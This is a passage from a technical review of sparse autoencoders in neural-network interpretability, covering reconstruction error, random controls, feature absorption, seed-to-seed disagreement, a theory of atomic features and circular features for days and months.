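One of Engels and colleagues' own checks is another counterexample. They built each artificial activation by adding about 100 vectors from a set of 100,000 random ones in 4,000 dimensions, and simulated an SAE by leaving out some of the vectors. The remaining terms were exactly right and there was no noise, but the linear map still did not fully predict the missing part. A similar failure occurs with three atoms in a plane, no two parallel. A linear map that maps two of them to zero also maps the third to zero, so it cannot separate the terms the SAE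 has learned from those it has not.

The method worked better on more realistic artificial data. The researchers made these data by replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums with known terms. They added noise to the data to stand in for the dense component, and this noise had a correlation of 0.98 with the estimated dense component. They also added noise to the SAE's output, and that noise had a correlation of 0.90 with the nonlinear error. From this, they suggested that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE reconstructing some features inaccurately, and that the dense component is mostly in the linear error.

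The one-pass encoder's suboptimal coefficients (its amortisation gap) are probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error in the dictionaries that Engels and colleagues tested. They kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that used the same number of active atoms for each activation. The total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

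This doesn't fully rule out the encoder as a cause. O'Neill and colleagues' experiments suggest that a weak encoder can also lead to worse atoms during training, and a search with those atoms would not fix them. Gradient pursuit is also not guaranteed to find the best code.

A trained SAE can leave substantial error even on additive data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated exact sums of about 20 active features, drawn from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained only about 71% of the variance. Because the data were additive by construction, the remaining 29% is not evidence against additivity.

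An error might also persist for other reasons. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that even an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in the error if the feature varies widely while each atom is inactive. Such a feature could still have a fixed direction. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) instead suggests that the remaining error may depend on the curvature and dimension of the set of activations. This would bear more directly on linearity, especially if individual features were curved or circular. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the dense component as a proposed explanation and reports that nobody has yet identified such a component in a trained model.

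The failure could also occur because activations are not sparse enough. In Engels and colleagues' results, the nonlinear error fell when the SAEs used more active latents. If an activation were the sum of 200 fixed directions, an SAE limited to about 60 active latents would have to leave something out, even though the features added linearly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that some latents active on more than 10% of tokens represent real features. If so, some features are not very sparse, but they could still add linearly.

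### SAEs trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a control when testing whether sparse codes reveal learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a further control, they gave trained models a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

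The SAEs reconstructed the activations of many of the random models about as well as those of the trained ones. The latents also had similar interpretability scores, which again measured how well a written explanation of a latent predicted its activity. These scores were near chance for the control with inconsistent embeddings.

The random models' latents were simpler, however. They tended to respond to one or a few tokens in all layers, while the trained models' latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. This may partly explain the good reconstructions. A random model still assigns each token a fixed vector, and each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so traces of the token may survive throughout the network. The SAEs for the largest model had about 262,000 latents, roughly five for every token in its vocabulary, so some latents could represent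 tokens almost as separate data points.

Heap and colleagues also considered whether random networks preserve sums already present in their inputs. If $x = Dz$, multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a sum with the same coefficients and new atoms, so a random network's activations could be additive without any training. In toy experiments, a random two-layer network also made the data easier to reconstruct from few active atoms, even when its inputs were Gaussian and had no features. The architecture alone can therefore produce some of the sparsity that SAEs detect.

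This weakens good reconstruction as evidence for learned features, but it isn't evidence against linearity. Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found higher interpretability scores for a trained one-layer transformer than for a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also observed a larger gap for their smallest Pythia models, and they did not claim that SAEs find only what is also in random networks.

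### SAEs with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made the dictionary random instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In some versions they fixed the atoms at random directions and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they let the atoms move, but required each one to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents were as follows:

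| Dictionary | Explained variance | Accuracy when one latent detects a concept | Score for changing facts with latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Kept close to random starting directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random, with the activations' covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random, all directions equally likely | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

A reconstruction score can be misleading on its own. In the last row, 160 active atoms from an entirely random dictionary explain 43% of the variance. But full training leaves only 15% unexplained, about a third of what the better random dictionary leaves. Across the layers, models and SAE types compared, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 tests. This is evidence that the activations have structure that a learned sparse dictionary can exploit, although clusters could also produce such an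 advantage.

The dictionary kept close to its random starting directions can still learn a great deal. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that almost no feature direction would lie within the 0.8 limit of any atom by chance, but an SAE can benefit from training without such close matches.

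The other two columns measure how useful the latents are and are not evidence about linearity or sparsity. In these columns, the advantage of full training was smaller and often not statistically significant.

A random dictionary is also a fair control only if its codes are similarly sparse. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matched a random dictionary to a trained SAE in width and in the average number of active atoms, but not in how this number varied. The random code had a median of 50 active atoms, and 11% of its atoms were never active in the calibration sample, partly because all its atoms shared one threshold. To isolate the effect of the activations' structure, one could instead train the same SAE on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations. If it explained nearly 85% of the variance there as well, with the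 same number of active latents, the SAE's advantage over random atoms in the table would no longer be evidence that activations are sparse sums.

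## Whether the autoencoder finds the true terms of the sum

Even if activations are exact sparse sums of fixed directions, an SAE may describe them with different atoms and so fail to recover the true terms. A one-pass encoder can cause this, as in the three-atom example, and so can the training objective, as when a single atom for French questions had a lower penalty than the two true atoms.

### How sparsity can favour the wrong terms

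Suppose a parent feature, such as "animal", has direction $a$, and a child feature, such as "dog", has direction $c$. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The child is active only when the parent is, and every active feature has strength 1, so the activation is $0$, $a$ or $a + c$.

The true dictionary needs two latents for $a + c$, each with a coefficient of 1. A dictionary with the atoms $a$ and $(a + c)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only the merged atom, with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$. If the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

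| Activation | Share of inputs | L0 and L1 with the true atoms | L0 and L1 with the merged atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 20% | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| $a + c$ | 5% | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1.41 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.25 and 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them, and the wrong dictionary has the lower penalty by either measure. The amortisation gap does not contribute to this error, because a ReLU encoder with the rows $a - c$ and $\sqrt{2}\,c$ computes the merged code exactly. In that code, the "animal" latent is zero on every text about a dog, and no atom points along $c$.

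The merged dictionary belongs to a larger family. For a parent $i$, a child $j$ and any number $\lambda$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

The right-hand side subtracts $\lambda$ times the parent's direction from the child's atom and compensates with a larger parent coefficient. The coefficients stay non-negative for any $\lambda \ge 0$, and also for a negative $\lambda$ if the parent is always strong enough relative to the child. The merged atom is the case $\lambda = -1$, where the parent's coefficient is zero when the parent and child are equally strong.

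For $\lambda \ge 0$, the same two latents are active on the same inputs as in the true code, so L0 cannot determine $\lambda$. A latent could be active on exactly the texts about dogs while its atom represented "dog" minus half of "animal". An L1 penalty does depend on $\lambda$. If the atoms have length 1 and the true directions are perpendicular, the L1 norm is

$$z_i + z_j\left(\lambda + \sqrt{1 + \lambda^2}\right),$$

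which gets smaller as $\lambda$ falls. L1 therefore rewards merging even if it does not reduce the number of active latents. With a parent strength of 1.5 and a child strength of 1, going from $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = -1$ lowers the L1 norm from 2.5 to 1.91, although both codes use two latents.

The problem comes from the prior behind the L1 penalty, which treats features as independent and so penalizes "animal" in full even when "dog" is present. A prior that included the hierarchy would penalize the parent little or not at all once the child was present, so merging the two would reduce the penalty by much less.

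### Absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this failure "feature absorption" because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction. They first produced it by training an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped responding whenever the child was present, and the child's atom contained both directions. The other two features were unaffected.

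The researchers also proved that the loss falls steadily as more of the parent's direction moves into the child's atom. Their proof lets the atom's length exceed 1, which by itself lowers the atom's coefficient, but the formula above gives the same result for atoms of fixed length.

Absorption weakened but did not disappear under less idealized conditions. If the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent had a coefficient of 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. If the parent's strength varied slightly, that coefficient was 0.22 at a true strength of 1 and zero at a true strength of 0.75.

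Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letter of a word as the feature, because its labels are known. They trained a linear probe (a classifier that reads one direction of the activation) for each letter on Gemma 2 2B, and compared the probes with the latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs. In one SAE, a latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" was active instead.

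The atom of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But its coefficient was about five times as large as the main latent's, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Removing it no longer had a significant effect when the researchers first deleted the probe's direction from the atom, so the model was using the absorbed component.

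Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and a smaller number they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B with L1 or TopK. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or fewer active latents. Their measure counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over, so it probably misses partial absorption. It also relies on the network using the probe's direction for the letter, which the test on "short" supports for one word. Spelling is an unusual property, so the absorption rate for a property such as deception could be quite different.

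Absorption helps explain why sensitivity has been harder to achieve than specificity. The examples that activate a latent most strongly can all fit its label even if the latent misses other inputs that fit. Finding those misses requires checking inputs on which the latent does not activate.

### Splitting and decomposable latents

As SAEs get larger, a latent for a general property often splits into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They described a latent for base64 text (data written as ordinary characters) that became three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. Chanin and colleagues similarly found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and with a lower-case l.

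Splitting is easier to handle than absorption, since a researcher can combine the narrower latents to get the general property back. But it leaves unclear which SAE has the right terms. If the network adds one direction for "starts with L", the pair of latents is wrong, and if it adds a separate direction for each case, the single latent is wrong. Reconstruction error can't show which is right, because it usually falls as the SAE gets larger.

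*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether some size of SAE gives a complete list of indivisible features. The researchers trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Latents whose atoms had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, because they carried information it had missed. Latents above this threshold tended to increase the error, because the reconstruction then included the same content twice. Removing the similar latents from the smaller SAE when adding these ones solved this problem.

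Larger SAEs capture some information that smaller ones miss, and also divide up information that the smaller ones already capture. The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but they can still contain true terms of the sum.

A further result casts more doubt on whether SAEs recover the true terms. Some latents in the larger SAEs seemed to combine several latents from a smaller one. Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. The meta-SAE often split an atom into interpretable parts. For example, it decomposed a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

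We would expect this from absorption. A text about Einstein is always about a scientist, so a single merged latent has a lower penalty than separate ones. However, the network may have a true Einstein direction that lies close to "scientist" and "Germany", and a meta-SAE can find sparse descriptions of overlapping vectors whatever their origin. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the network processes the parts separately. Chanin and colleagues' test on "short" partly addresses this question by showing that one component of the atom could account for the effect on spelling.

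### Autoencoders that differ only by seed

If training reliably recovered the true terms, two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings should learn the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their initial weights.

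The researchers paired the latents one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42% of latents met this standard, and only 30% did in SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B.

Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every SAE held a random selection from one long list of true atoms, an overlap of 42% between two SAEs would leave only about 1% of latents ($0.58^8$) without a match in eight others. The results fit better with a core of latents that most runs find, plus a large remainder that runs rarely share.

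The unshared latents tended to have lower interpretability scores, but some had very good explanations, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So even if these latents are true terms, any single run misses many others like them.

Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. According to Paulo and Belrose, absorption becomes more common with longer training and with fewer active latents, but both changes made their SAEs agree more, while larger dictionaries made them agree less.

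SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap. But this agreement does not show that the atoms are correct, because in the parent-and-child example the merged atom has the lower loss for every seed, so every run could learn the same wrong dictionary.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that a latent from one run would have a similar counterpart in another. They did this for several models, layers, dictionary sizes and types of SAE. Stable latents, which were likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Each unstable latent mattered little by itself, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

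The unstable latents also lay in subspaces that reappeared from run to run, even though the individual atoms did not. For example, two SAEs could learn different pairs of atoms that span the same plane, as in Zhao's case of two features that always occur together. This supports the claim that the SAEs find the right subspaces but divide them up arbitrarily, which is weaker than the claim that they recover the true terms. The small effect of an unstable latent is also consistent with this, since the other latents in the same subspace can partly replace it.

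Similar performance therefore does not prove that two SAEs have found the same terms. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes, in its subtitle, that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility.

### Fragmented concepts in images

The usual training objective also assumes that neighbouring activations are independent. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each. An SAE's loss is a sum over these activations, so shuffling them doesn't change it, even though a patch of grass usually lies next to more grass.

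In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues link this to a common fault of SAEs on vision models. A latent for an object often fails to activate on some patches inside the object, and other latents activate there instead. They first confirmed that the activations of the image model DINOv2 depend on position by showing that a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than other patches from the same image did. They then designed an SAE that splits each patch's code into two parts. Training encourages one part to be similar in neighbouring patches and leaves the other to represent local detail.

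They compared this spatial SAE with ordinary SAEs on artificial sums of known atoms, using 300 matched pairs of runs for each type of encoder. With TopK, the spatial SAE recovered the known features better but reconstructed the activations less well in every pair, so choosing the SAE with the lower reconstruction error would always have meant choosing the one further from the true terms. BatchTopK gave the same result. ReLU gave a similar one, with the spatial SAE recovering the features better in about 85% of pairs. JumpReLU was the only encoder with which the spatial SAE usually did better on both measures.

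The researchers generated the artificial data with a different process from the one their SAE is based on, but they included the kind of spatial structure it can use. Nobody knows the true terms for DINOv2, so they used labelled regions of photographs and measured how well the best latent detected each class compared with a linear probe. This score rose from 57.5 to 65.4 with TopK, again with worse reconstruction. The latents therefore agreed better with human categories, which may or may not be the terms that DINOv2 adds together.

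### A theory in which the terms are unique

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg take the opposite view of this evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that true terms can exist even if SAEs of different sizes and seeds disagree, and that their theory predicts where the SAEs should agree.

Their postulate is an exact form of additive activations. For every input $x$, the representation is $f(x) = Az(x)$, where the $M$ columns of $A$ have length 1 and $z(x)$ is non-negative with at most $K$ non-zero entries. The directions must also be distinguishable in sparse combinations. For some fixed $\gamma > 0$, every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries must satisfy

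$$\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert .$$

Two different codes with $K$ active terms therefore never give the same activation.

Their first theorem adds a condition called richness. Every set of $K$ directions must occur together for some inputs, with strengths that vary freely enough not to lie in a finite number of smaller subspaces. Any other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly and meets the same condition on distinguishability is then at a disadvantage:

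- It cannot have shorter codes than the true dictionary.
- With the same number of atoms, it needs longer codes.
- With fewer atoms, it needs at least $2K$ active atoms for some inputs.

Earlier uniqueness results, including the classical one by Aharon and colleagues, compared dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. This theorem lets both vary.

The same paper contains a stronger bound for almost every choice of directions in $d$ dimensions. If the representation is rich, a dictionary with only $M' < M$ atoms needs codes of length

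$$K' \ge 1 + (d - 1)\,\frac{M - M'}{M}.$$

With 3,072 dimensions, some inputs require at least 32 active atoms if 1% of the atoms are left out, and at least 309 if 10% are left out. The researchers used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and published computer-checked proofs.

The richness condition rules out merged atoms. If "blue" and "square" vary in strength independently, no single "blue square" atom can represent every mixture of the two. But a hierarchy of features violates this condition, because no input contains the child without the parent. The theorem therefore does not apply to absorption. It also does not cover activations with a dense component or noise.

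### Which terms a small dictionary should find

A real SAE probably has fewer atoms than the network has features, and it fits the activations only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that as the dictionary grows, it recovers more of the true directions, starting with the most common. They call this the recovery principle.

Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ atoms recovers feature $i$, both its direction and when it is active, if

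$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. The theorem assumes that exactly $K$ features are active in each input, that the dictionary uses codes of length $K$, and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also requires each feature to be absent from a minimum share of the inputs in which any other feature is present.

The guarantee covers only a small part of the dictionary. If the shares follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the number of features it covers is proportional to $m^{1 - 1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$ and $m = 131{,}072$ atoms, this number is 362 times an unknown constant. The SAEs in the researchers' simulations recovered many more features, so the bound is probably loose.

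It is unclear whether trained SAEs get close enough to the best possible error. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had a large error on artificial sums even with the correct number of latents, although the directions in those data may be too crowded for the theorem to apply.

A third theorem covers hierarchies in which each parent has two children, exactly one of which is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary then has latents that are active when the parent is and, for each child, latents that are active when that child is. The theorem does not guarantee that these latents have the right directions, because the identity with $\lambda$ leaves the child's atom undetermined.

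Absorption does not contradict this theorem, because the theorem allows a child to be stronger than its parent. Suppose that "animal" has strength 0.4 and "dog" 0.8. If the merged atom $(a + c)/\sqrt{2}$ supplies all of "dog", it also supplies too much "animal", and correcting this would take a negative amount of $a$. The best non-negative fit with $a$ and the merged atom leaves an error of length 0.28, while the true atoms leave none. An SAE that may use two latents therefore reconstructs this activation better with the true atoms. Merging can still lower the loss under an L1 penalty or when too few latents are allowed.

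### Testing the theory on embedding models

The theory predicts that many atoms in small SAEs will reappear in all larger ones, that SAEs trained on different data will share atoms, and that large SAEs will recover both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions), which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of about 90 million texts.

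An atom counted as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. The table also gives the share of atoms in the Gemini SAEs that had a match in a second SAE of the same size with a different seed.

| Latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched across seeds, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
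| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 latents reappeared in all five larger ones. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts. This makes it hard to argue that larger SAEs simply replace general latents with narrower ones. In the SAEs with 32,768 latents, however, fewer than half of the atoms persisted, even though they needed matches in only two larger SAEs. The drop in agreement between seeds also fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs agree less.

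To test the second prediction, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of the data. Some pairs of selections, such as Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia data, had no datasets in common. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms had a match in another SAE, compared with at most 15% of principal components, with a median of 1%.

The low figure for principal components suggests that similar data alone do not explain the shared atoms. But this is a lenient comparison, because principal components must be perpendicular and can change a lot when the data change slightly. Cluster centres would be a harder test, because they would also match across datasets if the clustering method found the same groups of texts in each, even if there were no sum of features.

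Persistent atoms show that the data have a stable structure, but that structure need not be additive. In the earlier table with French questions, SAEs of every size and seed could learn the atom $(-0.6, -0.8)$, although those activations are not a sum. Merged atoms can persist for the same reason. The threshold is also too low to exclude them, since the merged atom $(a + c)/\sqrt{2}$ has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with both $a$ and $c$. A merged atom in one SAE could therefore count as a match for a true direction in another.

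Peng and colleagues simulated data that fit the theory exactly, using sparse sums in 512 dimensions with 8 active features, and trained SAEs with 8 active latents on them. With one setting for how quickly the features became rarer, between 92% and 99% of latents persisted, judged by the correlation of their coefficients at a threshold of 0.8. On the real embeddings, the SAEs with 4,096 latents reached only 60% and 66% by the same kind of measure, even at a looser threshold of 0.7. This gap doesn't refute the theory, because the real data could have many more rare features, or a number of active features that varies from text to text. But the gap is also consistent with many atoms not being true terms.

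### Parents that disappear and return

The third prediction concerns hierarchies such as continents and their countries, groups of species, and words that start with "a" and, within those, "ab". For each category, the researchers found the single latent that best detected it. Average detection was highest in autoencoders with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of the hierarchies, including the most general.

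For some parents, detection got worse before it got better. This table shows the share of words with three different beginnings that activated the latent for words starting with "a":

| Latents in the SAE | Active latents per text | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents available for a family. Suppose the true directions are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every input contains "pet" and one of the other two. With one latent, the best atom is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and the latent is active for the whole family. With two, the best atoms are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no single latent is active for the whole family. With three, each direction can have its own atom.

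They reinterpret polysemantic latents in a similar way. One latent in a small SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest SAE had a separate latent for each. In this example the smaller SAE's latent is the mixture, whereas Leask and colleagues describe latents in larger SAEs as mixtures of those in smaller ones. Both can be true of different latents, since a larger SAE may separate some features and merge others.

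However, the SAEs with more latents also had more active latents per text. When the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, parents no longer disappeared at middle sizes. Most of the splitting may therefore have been caused by too low a cap on active latents, rather than by the size of the dictionary. This supports the idea that parents and children can both be recovered, but it weakens the evidence that lost parents return because the dictionary has grown.

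### Choosing the number of active latents

An SAE has to merge features if its cap on active latents, $k$, is below the true number of active features. If the true features are $a$ and $c$ and $k = 1$, it can represent $a + c$ only with a single latent that merges the two. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reported in 2025 that the wrong number of active latents leads to incorrect features, and that similar atoms for related features can be a sign of this. Peng and colleagues found this sign in their own SAEs. Among the latents for words starting with "a" and its two-letter extensions, the median cosine similarity was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 64 active, but 0.008 in one with 131,072 latents and 128 active.

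On this basis, they suggest that Anthropic's large SAEs have too few active latents. In one of these SAEs, the atom for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to the atoms for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. Under their theory, each of these atoms would be merged with a direction for the region, and raising the limit on active latents would separate that direction from them.

Raising the number of active latents does not always help, however. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, raising it from 32 to 128 lowered persistence from 72.6% to 58.7%. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, more active latents meant less agreement between seeds. Chanin and colleagues found that in Gemma Scope SAEs with many active latents, the latents for a given first letter missed fewer words that began with it but also activated on more words that didn't. They concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity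 was unlikely to remove absorption.

The two groups therefore disagree about whether some setting yields both parents and children cleanly. The theory implies that such a setting exists if every input has the same number of active features, $K$. Nobody knows this number for a real model, and it probably varies between inputs. If it does, a fixed cap would be too low for some inputs and too high for others.

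The disagreement may also reflect the difference between embeddings and the layers of a language model. An embedding summarises a whole text, and training usually aims to place texts with similar content close together. This may favour stable directions for topics such as food or music. A language model layer has an activation for every token, and these activations also carry information that later layers use to predict the next token, including grammar, spelling and position. Many of the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in SAEs respond to such surface patterns. Persistence in embeddings is therefore only indirect evidence about language model layers, and Peng and colleagues name tests on the activations inside language models as a natural next step.

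## Features that are not single directions

A feature that occupies a plane or a curve has no single direction for a latent to match, so no encoder or training objective can recover it as one term of the sum. Researchers have found such features in several networks. Whether they count against additivity depends on which assumption they violate. The usual assumptions are that each feature has one dimension, that scaling a feature represents its intensity, and that features add together. Olah's definition of linearity includes only the last two.

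### What makes a feature multidimensional

Any two one-dimensional features can be relabelled as one two-dimensional feature, so the term needs a stricter definition. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that gives $d$ numbers for each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits these numbers into two parts, $a$ and $b$, whose joint distribution has one of two forms:

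1. $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so the parts are independent.
2. $p(a, b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1 - w)\,p_2(a, b)$, where $0 < w < 1$, $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$, and the two components do not overlap.

A place's latitude and longitude might have the first form. Dog breeds have the second, because each breed has its own direction and no two are active at once. A feature with neither form is irreducible.

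A circle is irreducible if its points are spread evenly. On the unit circle, the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1, but it can be 1 or −1 when the first is 0. The coordinates are therefore dependent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this, which rules out the first form of reducibility. No straight line contains more than two of the circle's points, which rules out the second.

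Taken literally, however, the definition would make seven isolated points on a circle reducible, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues therefore also measure how reducible a feature is. They use the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ under any rotation, and the largest fraction of points that fit in a narrow band around a line.

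### Circles for days and months

To find such features, the researchers grouped SAE atoms by cosine similarity. They expected a sparsity penalty to make an SAE cover a plane with many similar atoms instead of using several active latents for each point. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape the points formed.

In GPT-2, one group of features placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, had circles for days and months. The three GPT-2 groups ranked between 9th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. Most of the other high-scoring groups had no clear interpretation, so it is uncertain how common such features are.

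A circle in the activations might play no part in the model's computation. To test this, the researchers used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and the equivalent for months:

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 had the circles but could not do the arithmetic. For the other two models, the researchers fitted a linear map from five principal components of the activation to a circle. They then moved one day's point on the circle to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing all five components.

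*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that a circle in the plane found from the SAE atoms worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to layer 8 of Mistral. The directly fitted circle shifted the scores to favour the new answer over the old one by 2.58 on average, compared with 2.01 for the circle in the SAE plane. When both were applied to layer 6, the directly fitted circle had almost no effect, while the one in the SAE plane still favoured the new answer by 2.32. So the atoms jointly identified a plane that the model uses, even though no single atom represents the whole feature.

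Two further experiments favour a circle over seven separate directions in the same plane, which could explain some of the earlier results. In the first, the researchers moved the point to many positions inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. In the second, phrases such as "very late on Monday" had activations between those for Monday and Tuesday, which suggests a continuous representation of time.

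### A circle can be a term in a sum

A circle breaks one-dimensionality, but it can still be part of a sum. Suppose the first two entries of the activation represent the day and the third represents French:

$$x = r\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ 0) + s\,(0,\ 0,\ 1).$$

Changing $s$ makes the text more or less French without affecting the angle $\theta$, and changing the day leaves $s$ as it was. Engels and colleagues generalise this to

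$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ contains the coordinates of feature $i$ and the columns of $V_i$ span its subspace. Only a few features are active at a time, and their subspaces are nearly perpendicular. This is still an additive model, with small subspaces in place of single directions.

Scaling can also hold for features that are not single directions. In the GPT-2 groups, the strongest principal component behaved like an intensity, and the circle's radius grew with it. The points therefore formed a cone, so multiplying a point by a positive number keeps it on the cone at the same angle.

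However, the values on one circle do not add like separate features. If Monday is at 0 degrees and Wednesday at 103, the sum of their unit vectors points towards Tuesday, with length 1.25, so it cannot represent both days. This is consistent with the model above, in which a day is one feature with one value at a time. But the experiments did not test addition between features, because the interventions replaced everything outside the circle with an average.

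### How single atoms tile a circle

An SAE can represent a circle only by combining atoms or by tiling, which means assigning different atoms to different arcs. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and $N$ atoms of length 1 are evenly spaced around it. With one active latent, the SAE reconstructs each point as its projection onto the nearest atom's direction. With two, it can reconstruct each point exactly from the neighbouring atoms on either side, and the L1 norm of the code averages $(N/\pi)\tan(\pi/N)$ over the circle.

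| Atoms | Average squared error, one active latent | Average L1 norm, exact code | Arc on which each latent is active, exact code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 | 180° |
| 8 | 5% | 1.05 | 90° |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.01 | 30° |

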